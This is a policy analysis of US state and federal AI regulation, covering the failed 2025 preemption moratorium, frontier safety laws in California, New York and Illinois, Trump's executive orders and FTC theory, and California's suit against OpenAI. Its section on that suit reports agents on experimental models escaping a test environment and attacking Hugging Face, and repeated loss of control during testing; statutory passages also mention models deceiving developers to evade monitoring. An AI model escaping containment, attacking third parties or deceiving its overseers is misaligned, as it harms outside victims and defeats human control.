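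Groups concerned with catastrophic risk joined this coalition but did not lead it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, called preemption unacceptable until Congress sets "robust safety guardrails", according to GovTech's *U.S. Senate Votes to Strike Moratorium on AI Regulation*. The two senators who sponsored the removal hardly mentioned such risks. Cantwell named robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars after the vote, and Blackburn spoke on the floor about children, entertainers and authors. The vote is therefore good evidence that senators wanted to keep state consumer protection, but little evidence of how many would support rules for frontier models.

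### The last 48 hours

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn accepted the five-year compromise and dropped her plan to remove the moratorium. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), she said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

On Monday, opponents argued that the exemption would fail because of its "undue or disproportionate burden" test. A coalition of more than 130 organisations said that many child safety laws respond specifically to algorithms and so burden AI systems by design. The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, argued that the compromise was worse than the original in one respect, because even long-standing common law claims such as fraud and negligence would have to meet the test. Both statements are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from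 GOP Reconciliation Bill*, which Cantwell's staff issued that day.

Cantwell also raised an argument about protecting children, which was part of Blackburn's work and her reason for making the deal. Social media platforms choose what to show each user with algorithms that the bill would have counted as automated decision systems. Families, school districts and state attorneys general had brought thousands of lawsuits over those algorithms, and Cantwell warned in a Senate Commerce Committee release that companies would use the burden test as a defence. The bill's text did not settle whether courts would have accepted that defence, but companies could have tried it.

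Criticism also came from the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis used Bannon's programme to attack a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Tennessee's governor had signed the letter of 27 June, and its attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had said the same day that the moratorium was still too broad, so Blackburn would have had little political support at home for backing it.

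She withdrew on Monday evening. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) prints her full statement, which said that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then offered an amendment to delete the whole section, together with Cantwell, the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, and two more Democrats cosponsored it.

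The Senate reached the moratorium shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during the "vote-a-rama", the long run of amendment votes before a reconciliation bill passes. Both the Blackburn-Cruz compromise and Blackburn's new amendment were on the list of amendments. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz called up the compromise and told senators that Trump had described it to him as "a terrific agreement". He blamed its collapse on "outside interests" and listed China, Newsom, Bass, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" among those who hated the deal or the moratorium, but he did not mention the seventeen Republican governors.

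Cruz then withdrew the compromise and proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. He said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on it. Blackburn replied that Congress had repeatedly failed to legislate on new technology while the states had acted, and asked for a recorded vote. The Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) logged the start of the vote at 4:09 a.m. and the 99-to-1 result at 4:24.

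Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He also voted at noon against the whole budget bill, which passed 51 to 50 when Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version, without the moratorium, on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

### How close was it?

Ninety-nine senators voted for removal once the outcome was clear, but not all of them opposed a pause on state laws. Cruz voted for removal after arguing for a pause for weeks.

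Removing the moratorium over Cruz's objection would have taken four Republicans as well as all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, because an amendment fails on a tie. Two hours earlier, three Republicans had joined the whole caucus against a school voucher programme and lost 50 to 50. Collins and Murkowski had put their names to the amendment to remove the moratorium, Hawley had promised in June to strip it, and Blackburn would have been the fourth.

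By that count, her decision was enough to change the result. The estimate is rough, because Scott and Johnson also had doubts and Hawley might have accepted the compromise. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily", though he had an interest in saying so. But Jim Steyer, whose children's advocacy group Common Sense Media fought the moratorium, also thought that just hours before the vote it had looked likely to survive.

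After Blackburn withdrew her support, Republicans had little reason to fight for the moratorium. Their leaders wanted to pass the bill before the 4 July holiday and could lose only three Republican votes in the Senate. Keeping the moratorium might have lost them one of those votes, or Greene's in the House, while dropping it left intact the tax and spending provisions they cared about most. Attaching the moratorium to a bill that had to pass let its supporters avoid the sixty-vote threshold, but it also let a handful of Republicans block it. According to Axios (2025), the broadband condition backfired because advocacy groups could warn every state that its share of the $42 billion was in danger.

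The senators who led the removal did not reject federal preemption in principle either. Blackburn said the states should not be blocked "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell said the vote would help the two parties work on a national framework. They had rejected a moratorium that came with no federal rules, which left room for a bargain where Congress set a standard and displaced some state laws in return.

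After the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption, the law firm blog Inside Privacy reported. In September Cruz told a Politico conference that the moratorium was "not at all dead", according to Biometric Update. House Republican leaders tried in November to put a version into the annual defence bill. Prominent Republican governors objected again, and on 25 November, 36 attorneys general sent Congress another letter against the idea. This attempt also lacked support in the Senate, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), an article by an opponent of preemption. Since the defence bill was a different bill on a different timetable, the July result was probably not just due to the circumstances of one long night.

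## What do state AI laws require of developers?

The Senate vote left the states free to keep legislating. Within three months, on 29 September 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier models. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. These three laws deal with catastrophic risk and cover only the few companies that train the largest models. Other state laws regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or running a companion chatbot, whatever the size of the model. Federal proposals since the vote have treated the two kinds of law differently.

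### Which companies the frontier laws cover

Under SB 53 (reprinted in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

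Most of the duties fall on large developers, and only they can be fined for failing to publish or report. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained such a model would have to publish a short report when it released the model and notify the state of serious incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do either.

New York's legislators copied both definitions almost word for word when they amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois's act uses similar definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot, for example, has no duties under the New York law.

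Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A company that trained an equally capable model with less computing power would fall outside these laws. California's legislators anticipated this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, though the department cannot change the threshold itself.

California and New York both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

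### What developers must publish and report

Every large developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when one has them, how it protects models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a vague answer should be harder to defend in New York.

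The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its safety framework, but it is then legally required to follow them. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than contact details, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

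The laws also cover models that developers never release to the public. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, it goes to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

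Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, or within 24 hours in all three if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California and New York define the term narrowly. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm on the catastrophic scale also counts. The only incident that counts without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, and this must happen outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

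### Whistleblowers, penalties and audits

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only those employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable managers. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover lawyers' fees. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

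New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. Illinois protects employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
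| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate limits for first and later violations |
| Who can sue over safety duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Illinois's main addition is a requirement that, from 2028, large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act and their internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so in 2027 the Illinois act will add little to what California and New York already require.

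New York gives its new regulatory office more continuing power than California gives its regulator. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can also write further reporting rules without new legislation.

### Laws on the use of AI

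Colorado's 2024 act was the most ambitious attempt to regulate uses of AI. It covered "high-risk" systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race or disability. They also had to document the system's limits for their customers, which the act called deployers. Deployers had to run risk management programmes and assess the system's impact every year.

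None of this took effect. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026, and Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April to block it. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a law based on notice, which takes effect in January 2027. A business must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, it must also explain the system's role and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. Developers must still document their systems for customers, but the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. For example, a landlord must tell a rejected tenant that software influenced the decision, but does not have to check in advance whether the software discriminates.

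The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or violence, discriminate unlawfully, or produce child sexual abuse material. A system that unintentionally disadvantages one group does not violate the act, which requires little of developers who mean no harm. Only the attorney general can sue, and a company first has 60 days to fix a violation.

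Connecticut's SB 5, from 2026, combines several narrower rules, including safeguards for companion chatbots, notice to workers and job applicants about automated employment decisions, and marking of AI-generated media. It also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, so it is partly a frontier law, and a federal bill that displaced only frontier laws might remove some of its provisions and leave the rest.

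### No approval before release, and no power to stop one

None of the three frontier laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. SB 53 requires the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" a release, so a company can publish the report and the model together. No provision lets the state delay the release if the report is alarming.

New York's disclosure statement comes closest to a licence, because operating without one is illegal and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. But developers list names, addresses, owners and contact points in it, and the act gives the office no ground for refusing a company whose model seems dangerous. Illinois's audit, as Skadden describes it, is an annual compliance check that isn't tied to any particular release.

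Legislators in California and New York had considered stricter rules. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban, which applied if the developer itself judged the risk unreasonable, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments with lawmakers that removed the ban and reduced the fines.

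The laws set no minimum standard of safety. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in testing, but California and New York require no minimum amount of outside testing. Neither state's law lets members of the public sue over a breach of its safety duties. Laws on how AI is used have similar gaps. Texas, for example, forbids certain systems but acts only after a company has built or deployed one.

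### Too weak, or too costly?

Critics who want stricter rules can cite staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Companies set their own thresholds, run their own assessments and report on themselves. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large and far less for the leading developers.

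Supporters reply that a company now breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk or violates its own published framework, and that protected employees can report it. The legislature also presented transparency as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audits as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The audits answer part of the criticism, but an auditor checking compliance could still pass a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen a safety law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

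Developers have mostly complained about having several regulators. According to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Anthropic supported SB 53 early but would have preferred a consistent federal approach. OpenAI's position is disputed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the bill, alleged that the company had asked Newsom to "gut" it by exempting developers that work with the federal government on evaluations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had not opposed the bill and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards.

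The argument that the frontier laws cost too much looks fairly weak. They apply to very few companies, and California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three acts as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. California and New York can both accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. SB 53 also overrides city and county rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025, so Cruz's fear during the moratorium fight that mayors would add their own rules does not apply to frontier models in California.

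The acts are not identical, though, and New York's rule-making power could widen the differences. The patchwork objection is much stronger against the laws on AI use, which cover far more businesses and don't follow a shared template. A company selling hiring software in Colorado, Texas and Connecticut has to follow three laws written to prevent different harms.

### California's suit against OpenAI

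California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in the first big test of a state's power over a frontier developer's safety practices. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

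Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these were OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

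The complaint's title page lists the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers a whole community. Both are general laws that existed long before frontier AI. The title page does not list SB 53, but that law could still matter to the case, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

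Bonta's choice to sue under two general laws instead of SB 53 makes sense. SB 53's definition of an incident may not cover the Hugging Face attack, since the complaint's introduction alleges no deaths or injuries. The state would have to argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. SB 53's ban on misleading statements and its requirement that companies follow their own frameworks fit Bonta's allegations better, but the act's only remedy for breaking them is a fine. Under the general laws, a judge can order a company to change how it tests its models. Bonta is therefore asking a court for something close to the power that California's legislature left out of SB 53, although it would apply to one company and only after harm had occurred.

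Bonta is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once each against OpenAI's two corporate entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. It could also count many more violations, for example one for each customer misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

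OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted correspondence. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

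States without a frontier AI law can still sue developers under general laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under the state's consumer protection statute and for negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of everyone at the company who had raised a safety concern.

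## Can the president override state AI laws without Congress?

The president cannot override state AI laws by executive order alone. An order can displace state law only where it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or a statute, and no statute gives the president general power over AI. But the Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, and agencies can use their existing powers over grants and business practices. President Trump tried all of these approaches in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, days after Republicans in Congress dropped a block on state AI laws from the annual defence bill. A year later, no court had ruled on the order's legal theories.

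*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, objects that state laws create fifty regimes, push companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and sometimes regulate conduct in other states. The only law it names is Colorado's 2024 act. In it, Trump also gave his officials a series of tasks, most with deadlines. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, noted that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

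| What Trump ordered | Due | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Created 9 January, merged into a broader task force in October |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in June; a September notice on broadband money did without it |
| Commerce notice denying listed states leftover BEAD money | 11 March 2026 | Partial notice on 3 September, with nothing on AI laws |
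| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Dependent on the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Proposed 1 July, not final |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | Framework published 20 March |

The order also has carve-outs for child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchase and use of AI, but these only limit what the White House may ask Congress to preempt. Nothing in the text stops the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

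### Suing the states

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). The president's order gave the task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. The order suggested two grounds for these challenges and also covered laws "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment".

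One suggested ground for challenging state AI laws in court is the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that, even where Congress has passed nothing, states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. A state law that governs a chatbot trained in Texas and used everywhere is an obvious candidate for such a challenge. The main objection to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though farmers in other states raise almost all the pigs affected. Most state AI laws treat local and outside companies alike, as the pork law did, so a challenger would probably have to show that the burden on interstate trade far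 outweighs the local benefit, which is hard.

The other suggested ground is that existing federal regulations already preempt the state law. The weakness here is even more obvious, because there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the plan with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, where Congress chose to displace state rules. The task force can only ask judges to displace state laws, one at a time.

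A third theory is that some state AI laws breach the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information, and Commerce was instructed to include laws that might do so in its list. This could matter most for frontier models, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work mainly by making companies publish information. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) named both among the laws that Commerce might list. States can reply that courts have long accepted requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. But in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked part of a state law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that explaining its views on catastrophic risk is more like that reporting than like listing a product's ingredients.

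Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, rejected the Justice Department's AI task force when Bondi announced it. He told MS NOW, in *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*, that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or to punish states for passing them. His claim about punishment was stronger than his claim about lawsuits, because a federal court soon let the Justice Department join a case against Colorado.

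### The Colorado case

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026, less than three months before Colorado's act was to take effect. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company made a speech argument and a commerce argument. It said that preventing "algorithmic discrimination" would mean retraining or constraining its model Grok to express Colorado's view of fairness, and that the disclosure rules compelled speech as well. It also said that the act reached any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it.

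Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to intervene, and the court agreed. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Commerce had not yet published its list, but the department had little need for it to challenge Colorado's law.

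The federal complaint relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, rather than either of the grounds the order had suggested. The Justice Department argued that the act pressured companies to treat people differently by race or sex, because it required them to guard against unintentional differences in outcome between those groups. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The exemption was easier to challenge. Accepting the first argument would have been a much bigger step, because federal employment law has itself restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects since the 1970s, and the Supreme Court has never held that unconstitutional.

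On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the notice-based replacement, which dropped the duty of reasonable care that both complaints attacked. He signed it before a judge had ruled on either suit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The timing partly supports counting this as a win for the order, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act once and were trying to amend it when xAI sued. Proskauer read the suit as a sign that the company feared those efforts would fail. The litigation probably helped people who already wanted a weaker law, but it left no precedent that the administration could use against California or New York.

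On 13 October Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department, which took over its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body can still coordinate suits against states. But most of its remit concerns foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

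### Broadband money again

The order revived the idea that had caused trouble in the Senate, this time without a vote. It directed Commerce to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for building networks. NTIA expects about $21 billion of the programme's $42.45 billion to be left over, partly because the administration had cut construction costs.

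The legal theory is that an agency that distributes money may set conditions for receiving it. The objection is that Congress sets the conditions, and agencies can add only those the statute allows. The BEAD statute contains no AI condition, and the Senate had voted to remove the provision that would have added one. The notice objection to Cruz's version also applies here. The order applies the exclusion only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which is a partial concession to these objections.

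Commerce has not yet tested the theory. In April Lutnick promised guidance on the leftover money within a couple of months, and in June NTIA head Arielle Roth promised it by the end of summer. NTIA's 3 September notice covered only another round of construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) points out that later guidance will still have to name the states denied money because of their AI laws.

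Senators from both parties complained about the delay in a letter at the end of that month. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reports that Susan Collins, who had co-sponsored the removal of the moratorium, led the letter with the New Hampshire Democrat Jeanne Shaheen. New Hampshire received $18.6 million to build networks, and the exclusion would threaten the nearly $200 million it has left for everything else. The delay may also deter state legislatures from passing AI bills, because they cannot tell whether doing so would cost their states this money.

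Grant terms can be powerful when a state accepts them. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, describes a parallel case outside AI. The administration gave Newsom until 1 November to accept $1.42 billion for broadband construction, on terms that would stop California from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years.

Trump also told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants, but set no deadline. To receive a grant, a state would have to either pass no conflicting AI law or make a binding agreement not to enforce one while it received the money.

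### Two commissions

Under the plan, the FCC would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is formally the most conventional of the plan's methods, because a valid federal regulation overrides state law. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, which is quite different from requiring a developer to report a model's dangerous capabilities. Whether the FCC has this authority remains a hypothetical question because its 90 days start only when Commerce publishes its list.

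The FTC went further. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The statement interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The argument runs as follows:

- AI companies lead customers to expect the most accurate answer the system can give.
- A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideology, therefore deceives them.
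- The company has still deceived them if it did so to comply with a state law.
- A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, so federal law displaces it.

The FTC's (2026) announcement uses Colorado's act as its example and calls such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that the statement names the revised Colorado act. That is an odd choice, because it is hard to see how the revised act's notice and human review requirements would make a model give false answers.

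The preemption theory has a gap even against a law like Colorado's original. The FTC locates the deception in hiding the goal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) describes the target as outputs distorted towards "undisclosed objectives". A lender that adjusted its model to avoid discrimination and told its customers so would satisfy both Colorado and the FTC. If a company can obey both laws by adding a notice, the remaining argument for conflict preemption is that state laws obstruct some broader federal purpose, and Section 5 does not obviously have one concerning bias in AI.

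Critics also deny that the FTC can preempt state AI laws by policy statement. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the privacy group argued that only Congress can preempt these laws, and that a company which ignored them would be closer to deceiving consumers than one which complied. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) supports the objection to the FTC's authority. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view, set out in the introduction to a rule, that federal drug labelling law displaced state claims. The agency had given states no chance to comment on that view, a fault the FTC has avoided. But the FTC's policy statement would still only explain how it interprets its statute, and a court would decide the question for itself.

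The digital rights group EFF (2026), writing with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, objected to the administration's approach on First Amendment grounds. It argued that the statement would make the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the vague wording would make it easy for officials to pressure developers informally. Some of the FTC's natural allies had similar concerns. In the libertarian Cato Institute's *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agreed that state laws raise free speech problems but worried about federal regulators deciding what counts as accurate. The FTC's statement is in tension with the Justice Department's recent decision to join a company that was accusing Colorado of dictating what its model could say.

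Comments closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Companies' lawyers still have to take it seriously, because an FTC investigation is expensive whether or not the theory would survive in court. EPIC accuses the commission of using the threat of investigation to discourage compliance with state law.

### Pressure on Republican states

The White House has also relied on persuasion, and has had the most success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced a bill there in 2026 with the same thresholds as California's SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. Developers of widely used chatbots would also have needed a child protection plan.

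On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports these events and Fiefia's later win over a sitting Republican state senator in a June primary, with 69.5% of the vote. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 1 December he said he would bring the bill back. Opposing the White House on AI regulation did not stop him from winning the primary, though his win does not prove that Utah's voters wanted regulation.

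Florida resisted more openly. Four days after Trump signed the order, Politico quoted Governor Ron DeSantis as saying "we have a right to do this" about the state's plans for AI legislation. Florida later sued OpenAI under general laws, which are much harder to describe as onerous AI rules.

Democratic states largely ignored the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, and Illinois and Connecticut followed in 2026. So the order may have most influenced Republican legislators, who care more about the president's opinion and whose votes had helped defeat the moratorium.

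### What has Washington offered instead?

Trump's order promised a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress has not passed one, and the administration's own measures on model safety are voluntary.

The oldest of them is testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with it in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Developers choose whether to give CAISI access to their models, and it cannot stop a release.

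In spring 2026 the administration considered more systematic vetting. Drafts of an executive order would have asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing in May, and the version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that some operators of critical infrastructure would also get early access. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, only "encourages" developers to take part, and its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

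The pressure for something stronger grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Trump at first dismissed it, and in September he called fears about AI a "hoax" (CNN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026). Later that month he hosted AI executives at the White House, and on 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day he ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, in their official documents.

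Under the accord, each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. These written commitments go further than California's law, and they came more than a year before Illinois's audits are due to begin. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Unlike California's law, it sets no penalty for breaking these commitments. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, which would be a more conventional use of Section 5 than the one it proposed in July.

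Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026) lists its other leaders as the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Trump has argued that slowing down could help Chinese companies, and that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI.

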